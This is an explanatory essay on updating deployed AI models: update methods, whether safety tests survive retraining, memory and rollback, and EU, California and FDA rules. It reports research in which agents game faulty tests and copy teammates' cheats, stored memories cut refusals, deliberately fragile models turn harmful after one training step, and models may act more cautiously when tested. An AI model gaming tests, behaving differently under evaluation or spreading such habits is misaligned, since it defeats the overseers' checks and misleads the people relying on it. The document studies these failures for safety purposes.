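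| Search and stored memory | Next request that finds the entry | Saving a document or lesson | A search and a longer prompt | Delete the entry | Yes | The search misses it |
| Reward-guided decoding | Next answer, once a scorer exists | Training the scorer | High | Switch it off | Only the scores | It exploits the scorer's mistakes |
| Cartridges | About half an hour | Eight chips for that time | Low | Unload the cache | Only the source text | It adds knowledge but little skill |
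| Supervised fine-tuning | Up to an hour | Low for a small dataset | No extra | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Only the training data | Forgetting |
| Self-distillation | Up to an hour | Higher, as the model writes answers | No extra | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Only the training data | It can preserve outdated beliefs |
| Online reinforcement learning | Up to an hour | High, with many answers per prompt | No extra | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Only the answers and rewards | It learns from noise and exploits the reward |

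### One company, three updates

Suppose an insurance company uses the same model for its customer chatbot and its own programming. A law that takes effect today requires every sale to include a notice about cancellation rights. Customers will slowly tire of the chatbot's cheerful tone over the coming year. The programmers are about to adopt a new software library.

**The legal rule** belongs in the prompt, because nothing else takes effect as quickly or is as easy to check. The company should add the rule as written and delete any rule it replaces, without running an optimiser. *RECAP* (Deshpande, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation at the bank Capital One. Rules were added, changed and removed over 15 to 20 steps, and the model had to comply before anyone could give feedback. Across four models, no prompt-adaptation method significantly improved on adding the current rules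 to each request.

Some optimisers made results worse. GPT-OSS-120B satisfied the rules 63.0% of the time with the simple approach and 45.4% with ACE. ACE's notes had grown to 9,000 characters, and the model refused 14% of requests, often because outdated notes seemed to contradict the current rules. Another optimiser kept early instructions in place, and 31% of a smaller model's answers followed rules that no longer applied.

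Even 63% is far too low for a legal duty. The tests combined many rules about length, tone and keywords, so the model may follow a single clear rule more reliably, but the company shouldn't rely on that. Ordinary software can attach the notice to every sale. For rules that need judgement, the company can later train the model to follow whatever policy text it receives, so that the next change in the law would need only new text. *CARE* (2026) does this for customer-service agents by training on failed conversations held under different versions of a company's policy and judging each conversation by the version in force at the time.

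**The change in taste** calls for new weights because customers may dislike the tone without being able to say what they want instead. Every few months, the company should ask a fresh sample of customers to compare the current model's answers, refit the reward model, and use online DPO to train the current model on its own answers. The most similar method in the eight-method comparison was DPO-style, and it coped with new domains and noisy signals. Using GRPO on raw clicks would be riskier, given its results on share prices.

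Updating every few months is probably often enough. Xie and colleagues found that reviews by the same person became less alike slowly, with average similarity falling from 0.49 within a week to 0.44 after two years. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 patterns in what real users engaged with, and in 77% of them the user kept returning to the same category. These are rough proxies for taste in chatbot answers, but they suggest discounting old comparisons only lightly.

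Customers who differ from the majority need personalization, such as a persona in the prompt. For one simulated user whose tastes shifted, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) found that an agent with an up-to-date summary of the user's preferences did better than one that searched old records, because the search often missed stored preferences.

For **the software library**, the model first needs the current documentation, which a search tool can supply from the first day. If the programmers use the documentation heavily, a cartridge makes each request cheaper and can cover more text than fits in the prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written material, for a model that can read only 128,000 tokens at once. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 points higher on a standard measure of translation than it did with the first 130,000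 tokens of the book in its prompt. When a new version of the library comes out, the company can train a new cartridge and discard the old one.

If the model then calls the right functions but still writes code that fails, the company can use GRPO with automated test results as the reward. Tests are a far more reliable signal than share prices, though the model may still learn to exploit gaps in them.

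The three updates also affect one another. Whenever the company retrains the model for taste, it should check that the new version still follows the legal rule. It will probably also have to retrain the cartridge, because its internal values were fitted to the old weights.

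## Do safety tests still hold after an update?

Safety testing before a release assumes that people will use the same model that was tested. Every kind of update weakens that assumption, including updates that don't change the weights.

| What changes | What the earlier tests examined | What they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | An older checkpoint | Anything the training disturbed, including refusals |
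| Weights that learn from live use | The first of many versions | Every later version |
| Reward-guided steering | The unsteered policy | Answers that the scorer favours |
| System prompt or written rules | The same weights with different text | Behaviour under the new text |
| Memory and search | The memory at test time, often empty | Everything stored since |

Learning after deployment can make a safety test result invalid even if no one attacks the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

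A newer version isn't necessarily safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke constraints less often in five families and more often in four. The violation rate rose by 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT.

### Identical answers, different responses to training

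*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model's inputs and outputs before release, however thoroughly, can't guarantee that the results will still hold for later versions.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a prompt x and an answer y that the model must never give to it. A model f with weights θ is *statically aligned* if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

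For alignment after an update, they consider a single training step on a dataset V:

θ_new = θ − α · ∇L(θ; V)

The model is *V-robust* if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every step size α. A step size of zero changes nothing, so a V-robust model must also be statically aligned. V-robustness is only a minimum requirement because it covers a single step, and real updates take many.

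According to the theorem, static alignment doesn't imply V-robustness, and no test limited to inputs and outputs can certify V-robustness, even with unlimited queries. This holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions.

Two models can have different weights even when no test of their outputs can distinguish them. For example, two small models might each have two weights, a and b, and multiply their input by a × b. If both weights are 1 in the first model, and they are 10 and 0.1 in the second, both models return their input unchanged.

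Both models then take one training step on the same example, which calls for a slightly higher output. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the model's other weight, so the same example changes the two models by different amounts. With an input of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the first model's output rises by about 2%, to 1.01 × 1.01, or about 1.02. The second model's output rises by about 100%, to 10.001 × 0.2, or about 2.

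Different settings of a network's weights can give the same answers, and a large network has far more such settings than a small one. Bakman and colleagues prove that under some of these settings, a training step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer to an unrelated prompt. The number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the model's spare weights.

They also built fragile versions of two open-weight models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. These versions passed tests of privacy, refusals and honesty. After a single training step on 32 ordinary instruction examples, they revealed information they had seemed to forget, complied with many harmful requests and gave false answers to trivia questions. On one set of harmful requests, the smaller fragile model's rate of safe responses fell from 95% to 9%. The original models hardly changed after the same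 step.

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. The original models stayed stable, which suggests that an extreme reaction to one training step is uncommon. But many steps of fine-tuning on harmless data often cause a milder failure by weakening a model's refusals. The fragile models also didn't answer exactly as the originals did, so a broader set of questions might have exposed them.

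The theorem means that a test passed before an update can't be treated as a guarantee about the updated model. Output tests are still useful, because running them on the updated model provides information about that model.

### Changes in behaviour without changes in weights

Stored memories can weaken refusals too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through a set of software problems three times and save strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. Adding the saved strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%, with no change to the model's weights.

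An agent can also learn harmful behavior from records of its past successes. In a related test, Shao and colleagues gave models invented histories in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In one history, a medical assistant had earned good feedback for reassuring people, so the model told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The team wrote these histories to create a conflict between feedback and the user's interests, so the test shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

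Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave broadly, including in ways unrelated to the examples.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that share a workspace also learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on released models with fixed weights. Agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

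Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. Team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 44% of single agents cheated when given the same sentence. A later experiment changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. This is stronger evidence that the example itself spreads cheating.

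Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected submission still shows other agents a method that passes the test.

How long the effect lasted depended on what agents could still see. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

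Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So not every model is affected, and testing each agent in isolation might not reveal which models are vulnerable. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests. The experiments used problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, and most began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating would start and spread in real projects.

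Ideas unrelated to the task seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread causes such as whale welfare and AI supremacy through groups of six coding agents. Harmful causes spread less than harmless ones, the strongest models mostly resisted, and a short warning in the system prompt gave nearly complete protection. But in Vaid's experiments, agents cheated despite an explicit rule against it. One likely reason is that cheating helps an agent finish its task, while promoting a cause distracts from it.

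### Misalignment that appears after release

Companies publish risk reports to explain why they consider a model safe enough to use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these reports rely too heavily on a model's motives at the time of testing. A model might adopt a harmful goal only in rare situations that tests may not include, such as an unusually ambitious task with real resources. It could then pass the goal to other copies of itself through shared code, memory files or public posts. As an example of traits spreading after release, Redwood cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

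Of the reports Redwood reviewed, only the one for Claude Mythos Preview discussed this risk. Anthropic argued there that copies of the model communicate mostly through text that people or software check, so someone would probably notice if harmful information spread to hundreds of copies over several days. Anthropic also judged that the model wasn't careful or strategic enough to avoid detection.

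Redwood largely accepts this reasoning for that model but expects it to weaken as models improve. It also found that the report's overall conclusions didn't refer to the analysis. Redwood proposes treating spread between copies as a separate risk and assessing whether a model's motives stay stable during use.

Redwood itself considers the danger quite unlikely with current models. Vaid's results support one part of the argument, that behaviour can spread between copies with fixed weights. They don't show that long-term goals spread in the same way, because the agents copied a shortcut for their current task.

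Anthropic acknowledges that no assessment can cover every situation a model will encounter, so it included records from an internal trial of the model. These records make the tests more realistic, but the tests become less useful when staff start using the model in new ways.

### Testing 34 versions a week

The most direct remedy is to test every new version. If Cursor's five-hour cycle ran continuously, it would produce 33 or 34 versions a week. If a thorough review took two experts five days, reviewing every version would take about 336 person-days a week, or 67 full-time testers, and 24 newer versions would appear before each review ended.

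Automated tests are much cheaper. A developer needs about 2,300 harmful prompts per version to detect a fall in refusals from 99% to 98%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. That comes to about 78,000 answers a week, which a large company can afford. But if the suite has 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, at least one will show a significant change for 64% of updates that changed nothing. Stricter thresholds reduce these false alarms but require more prompts.

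Small losses are harder to catch. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, detecting the loss from a single update takes about 163,000 prompts per version. After 34 updates, the rate has fallen from 99% to 95.6%, and about 350 prompts are enough to detect the difference. Developers should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review. Quick tests for every version and a full review every week or two would be a practical compromise, though people would use many versions that no expert had examined.

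Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model may adapt to tests that are repeated, especially if the results feed back into its training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an accepted update with different tests from those used to select it. Chan also suggests checking that behaviour stays consistent when irrelevant details change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws change. Such tests don't need new correct answers every time a rule or preference changes.

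A safety test can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of finding no failures. A service handling a million conversations a day would still have about ten failures daily. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly notes that stored lessons and skills can remain harmless until a later task activates them.

Tests should also cover the whole system, including its memory, tools and workflow. A developer can't examine every user's memory, but could test the system with a sample of real memories and with others that contain planted problems. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes tests of whether a model continues bad behaviour that it finds in memory files, shared code or summaries.

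### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from a missed fault by giving a new version to 1% of users first. With a five-hour cycle and a one-day trial for each version, about five versions would be on trial at once. Each would have fewer users, so uncommon faults would be harder to find. A trial also catches only harms that appear quickly and that the developer measures, and GPT-4o's flattery did not meet both conditions.

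Restoring an old checkpoint brings back the old weights exactly. If a fault built up over many updates, the developer may have to go back to the last fully reviewed version and lose all the learning since then.

Restoring weights doesn't restore memories, prompts or shared files, which need their own saved versions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) shows how to save and restore such versions for a system in which only a rules file and a safety prompt can change. The system permits one small change at a time, saves each accepted change as a new version, and restores the files exactly if it rejects a change.

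In a shared workspace, marking an entry as wrong may not be enough. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid didn't test that. A rollback also can't remove code that an agent has already published elsewhere.

### Limits on distance from the tested version

The Oxford group proposes requiring a deployed model to stay within a set distance of the tested version, with automatic retesting if it moves too far. Choosing a distance that reflects safety is difficult.

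Average KL divergence can stay low even after a dangerous change. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a harmful request, and an update reduces refusals on those prompts from 99.9% to 0.1%. The KL divergence on each harmful prompt is about 6.9, but if nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is only 0.0007. The developer should set a separate limit for harmful prompts. A limit on how far the weights can move would not catch changes in memory, because those changes leave the weights the same.

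Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the single distance with a certified region of weights. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer states a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.
2. An algorithm finds a range for each weight and proves that the model meets the requirement on a set of test examples whenever every weight stays within its range.
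3. After each update, the software moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

If a weight may vary between 0.8 and 1.3 and an update would set it to 1.5, the software sets it to 1.3. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. The limit that Bakman and colleagues proved for output tests doesn't apply here, because this approach examines the weights themselves.

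Because the set of examples is finite, the certified accuracy also has to exceed the requirement by a safety margin. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is about 4 percentage points.

The experiments covered tasks such as recognising digits and classifying hate speech. In deeper networks the bounds become looser, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. It's also hard to turn "refuses dangerous requests" into a requirement that covers every wording of every request. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where the requirement specifies which actions are safe in which situations. For large chatbots, certified regions are still more a research direction than a substitute for retesting.

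### Update logs

A log of updates helps people find out which change caused a problem and which test results still apply, though it can't make an update safe. It should record the data, the reason for each change, the test scores and the exact version that users received.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model's published safety results still apply after an update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested. Eight kept public changelogs, but only two of those flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

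The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that the files haven't changed. A full record would also have to cover prompts, filters and memory.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that the response to an update should depend on what changed. A new dangerous capability or a large change in refusals would require full retesting. A measurable change in behaviour would require new documentation, and a changed component, such as a system prompt or filter, would require a public log entry. Their numerical thresholds are only examples.

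Such rules need to cover the combined effect of small updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's promise to retest before major updates that could meaningfully improve capabilities. Under that promise, thirty-four small updates might never trigger a retest, even if together they led the model to comply with many requests it used to refuse.

### Checks on internal mechanisms

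The Oxford group suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour still work after an update. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every update instead of testing a sample of the endless possible prompts. It might also detect that a mechanism was weakening before the model began to answer requests it should refuse.

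In Cao and colleagues' study of fine-tuned models, a probe showed a change just before the answer began but none at the end of the user's request. A developer who checked only the end of the request would have missed the weakened refusals.

Internal checks can also detect some effects of memory. Vaid trained a probe on a small Llama model to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. The scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission. An agent that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and one that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlapped. The Oxford group acknowledges that there are no mature methods yet for following such features through repeated updates.

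Until they do, a developer can make a trial update to a copy of the model and run the tests again. This could reveal fragility that tests of the original would miss, but the result depends on the training data. When Bakman and colleagues updated their fragile models on mathematics problems instead of general instructions, most of the hidden behaviour stayed hidden. The trial should therefore include data similar to the data planned for real updates.

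## Should a deployed policy keep learning, and what does the law require?

Developers can update a released model every quarter, every few hours or never. The right choice depends partly on how well the update methods work and partly on who should decide how the model behaves.

### The argument for never stopping

*Position* makes the most complete case against freezing. Its argument has five steps:

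1. A system should stop learning only once it has found the best policy available to it. One checkers program has solved the game, so further learning couldn't improve its results.
2. Most systems work in a world too complex for any policy they could represent, or for the data and computing power they have. They never reach the best policy.
3. The world also keeps changing after release.
4. Many systems still receive a reward after release, which shows how well they are doing in the situations they meet.
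5. A system that uses this reward can do better than one that ignores it, so the best system never stops learning. Ignoring the reward wastes performance for as long as the system is in service.

The paper names four sources of change for the third step. A system's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what people like. Conditions can change for outside reasons, such as the season or a new regulation. The people in charge may revise their goals, and the system may face situations that were not in its training.

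Its strongest example besides Cursor's Tab model is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which chooses a driver for each passenger. Every choice moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger. In 2021, Lyft began updating its matching policy from live results, after experiments that alternated between the old and new policies in real use. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. But Lyft's success is weak evidence about chatbots, because a completed ride is a clear signal and a matching policy has no refusals or honesty that further training could weaken.

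The argument also doesn't settle how often to update. The paper accepts that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, and objects mainly to people deciding when it happens. Suppose a policy loses one point of quality a month and each update restores it fully. With quarterly updates, the policy is on average 1.5 points below its best. Updating every five hours would gain almost 1.5 points, which has to outweigh the harm from noisy feedback and from versions that no expert has reviewed. If quality falls by ten points a month, the gain is almost 15 points, and frequent updates look much better.

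The fourth step needs a reward that people can trust, and the paper limits its claim to cases that have one. It counts clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable signals, and so assumes that the problem in Meta's experiment with hearts won't arise. In that experiment the hearts were a real signal, but training on them made the chatbot say goodbye too often. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks with a checkable outcome, such as code that has to pass tests, and weakest for advice that users judge by how it feels.

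*Position* also disputes that frozen models are safer. It argues that they either get worse or need people to step in, and it treats both as risks. But a person who has to step in before each update can also refuse the update. *Position* adds that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new laws without full retraining. However, users' reactions contain no information about a new law, so someone has to build the law into the reward first.

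### How a model's values might change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways that learning after release could change a model's values.

The first is through data that nobody has selected. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but after release a model learns from whatever work people give it. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of pretraining data, and a model that keeps learning could learn it after release.

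The second is through reflection. A model might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, and decide that one always comes first. It might also replace several values with a single simpler principle, as some people move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. Developers may encourage such reflection. In its constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them. With lasting memory, the model could keep its conclusions for later conversations.

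Third, values can spread between copies of a model that share memories or weight updates. Values that lead a model to seek influence would spread most easily, because they give the model a reason to pass them on. These processes could also reinforce one another. A model might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal to other copies through a shared memory.

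The evidence for the three is uneven. Experiments on user feedback and on harmless fine-tuning data already show that unselected data can damage a model's behaviour. Vaid's experiments show cheating spreading between agents, but they don't show long-term goals spreading. The case for change through reflection rests mostly on analogies with people, and according to the post, several other researchers disagree about what would trigger it.

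The post favors updates that are bounded and readable. A bounded update can't take the model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. A readable one, such as a note in plain language, lets a person or a monitoring program spot a worrying change and remove it. But an agent could copy the text files that define its personality much more easily than it could steal its weights.

Companies may not be able to keep to such updates. According to the post, they will probably avoid publicly releasing models with unbounded, unreadable learning, but open-source developers may release them. If those models are much more capable, other companies will be tempted to do the same. Some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, may also require lasting changes to the weights.

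Learning after release could improve safety in some ways. If a model's memories were readable, monitors could check them as well as its reasoning. Developers could retrain a model soon after it mishandled a new situation, which might work more reliably than adding a line to its system prompt. A model that remembered its past actions could also give a fuller account of them, if it was honest.

### Reasons to keep a model the same

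Many users have good reasons to want a model that stays the same, even when a newer one is better on average. A company that has tested its prompts on one version can *pin* that version, so its software keeps using it until the company has tested the next one. Researchers need fixed versions to repeat their experiments.

Other users are attached to a model's manner. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

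Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show that it was good for them, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were also drawn back to a chatbot that flattered them. But people had built habits and creative work around the model, and they got no warning the first time it was withdrawn and about two weeks' notice the second. A longer overlap between versions would reduce this harm without requiring a company to run every old model forever.

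Pinning a version protects users only while the provider keeps it running. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it for as long as they like. Users of a model that changes every few hours, by contrast, have no stable version to ask for. Over a year, the model could change as much as GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o, without any single change large enough for users to notice and object to.

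### Old values or the loudest users' values?

Some critics worry that frozen models will entrench the values of one period, the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues simulated. Others worry that adaptive models will follow whoever supplies the feedback.

Freezing one version does little to entrench old values if a successor trained on fresh preference data replaces it within months. The greater danger is that each successor inherits an outdated AI judge and reference policy, because developers can then release a new model every quarter whose values hardly change.

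How worrying it is for a deployed model to keep learning from its users depends on which users give feedback. Suppose 10% of users supply 60% of the comparisons between answers A and B. Of these active users, 80% prefer B, compared with 30% of everyone else. Only 35% of all users prefer B, but B wins 60% of the comparisons. If the reference policy splits evenly between A and B and β = 0.5, training on this feedback makes the model give B 69% of the time, compared with 22% if it were trained on a representative sample.

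Updating more often would only bring this error into the model sooner. It would also give organised groups a reason to send more feedback, since they could see the effect within hours. A frozen model can have the same bias if its labellers were unrepresentative, but the bias can't grow while the model is in service.

How a developer selects the people who give feedback matters more than how often it updates the policy. A quarterly update based on a representative sample of users is likely to track changing values better than an hourly one based on volunteers. Hourly updates make more sense for signals that don't depend on who responds, such as whether a program runs.

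### Who may authorise a change?

At present, the developer usually decides when and how to update a deployed policy, as OpenAI did with the Model Spec and the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Users influence these decisions through their feedback, but they don't vote on them. *Position* would instead let the system decide when and how to update itself.

Continual learning can also let users change a model without intending to. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). A developer's model doesn't discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not have been able to foresee or detect it. The developer understands the risk better but no longer controls the model. Wilf-Townsend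 doesn't claim to know who should be liable.

He expects pressure for continuous monitoring of models after release, possibly including each user's own version. Such monitoring could catch a harmful change early, but it could also mean watching what individuals do with their models.

An alternative to approving every version is to approve the limits of change in advance. For instance, a developer could allow live feedback to alter the length of answers, but not refusals or medical advice. It would specify the data to be used, the tests each update must pass and the person who can stop the updates. Updates within the limits could then go ahead automatically, and any others would need a new decision. European and American law both contain versions of this idea.

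### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest ongoing rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among these uses. A provider must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling such a system, to show that it meets the requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) advises companies not to wait, because the assessments haven't changed and take a long time to prepare.

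Under the amended AI Act, an update to a released system is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

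A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but providers can carry it out themselves, without an outside body, for every Annex III use except biometrics. The source for this, the European Commission's *Article 43*, still shows the wording from before the July amendments.

Under the same article, a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the change at the start.

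Article 15 of the Act also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from which applicants got jobs. If managers mostly hired people whom the tool had ranked highly, its past mistakes would look like successes.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to a hiring tool that its users regularly retrain on the latest twelve months of applications. Even if the new data are of the same kind, the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change, so it isn't obvious whether the update is routine. Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications. His paper, written for the think tank CERRE, had support or input from companies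 including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading.

If the provider of such a tool updated it quarterly, its first assessment could specify the source of new data, the tests and the largest acceptable difference in accuracy between groups. An update within those limits should need no new assessment, but adding an analysis of applicants' videos probably would require one, unless the provider had planned for it.

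A provider that updates the tool **every few hours** could use the same exemption, but it would have to predict what the tool might learn from live use and ensure that every version stayed within the limits. Minor updates could also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether they have, though he notes that this would add to providers' costs.

Keeping each system within its own limits may still not be enough. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But it also changes the risk scores the second system receives, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system.

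If a provider lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements as long as its design stays the same. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption. Frequent updates therefore put the exemption at risk, although the amending regulation's explanation doesn't make clear whether retraining on newer data of the same kind counts as a design change.

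The Act exempts research and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a provider can't avoid the rules by calling an update a test. The Act separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. As Schnurr points out, it has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, so it is unclear when an A/B test of a new version counts as a release.

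Most chatbots and coding assistants aren't high-risk systems, so the rules on substantial modification don't apply to them, however often they're updated. They also have no conformity assessment to compare a new version against. But if a company builds a tool on a chatbot to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the weights. Other duties apply to ordinary chatbots whether or not they're updated. Since 2 August 2026, for example, users have had a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system.

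### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. When these developers release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, they must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

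The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its criteria for deciding whether a change is big enough to need a new report. The developer is therefore the first to judge its own updates, though outsiders can read the criteria.

A quarterly update that made a model much better at hacking would very likely need a report, while one that only made its tone less cheerful probably wouldn't. An update made every few hours would rarely be substantial by itself. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one might therefore never publish another report, even after hundreds of updates. It could avoid this by comparing each version with the one covered in its last report.

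SB 53 doesn't cover models below the computing threshold. Wilf-Townsend notes that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use, because the computing power used before release will indicate less about what a model can do. The law's risk assessments also cover only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model that became more flattering with each update would fall far below that standard.

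### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed system for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, federal law has let medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for the FDA to review along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

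The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every quarter on images from new types of scanner, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new purpose outside the plan, and would generally need a new submission.

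The guidance also allows automatic updates, so it doesn't rule out a new version every few hours, provided each one passes the tests in the protocol. But doctors may need days to confirm whether a patient had a stroke, so reliable new labels would arrive too slowly to justify such frequent updates. Testing dozens of versions a week on the same scans would also let some pass by luck.

These plans are only for medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device merely because people ask it about their health, so its developer can change its medical answers without a plan. If the developer marketed it for diagnosing disease, the FDA's rules could apply.

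None of these laws would have required OpenAI to get outside approval for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT was neither a high-risk system under the EU Act nor a medical device. If SB 53 had been in force, it would have required at most a published report.
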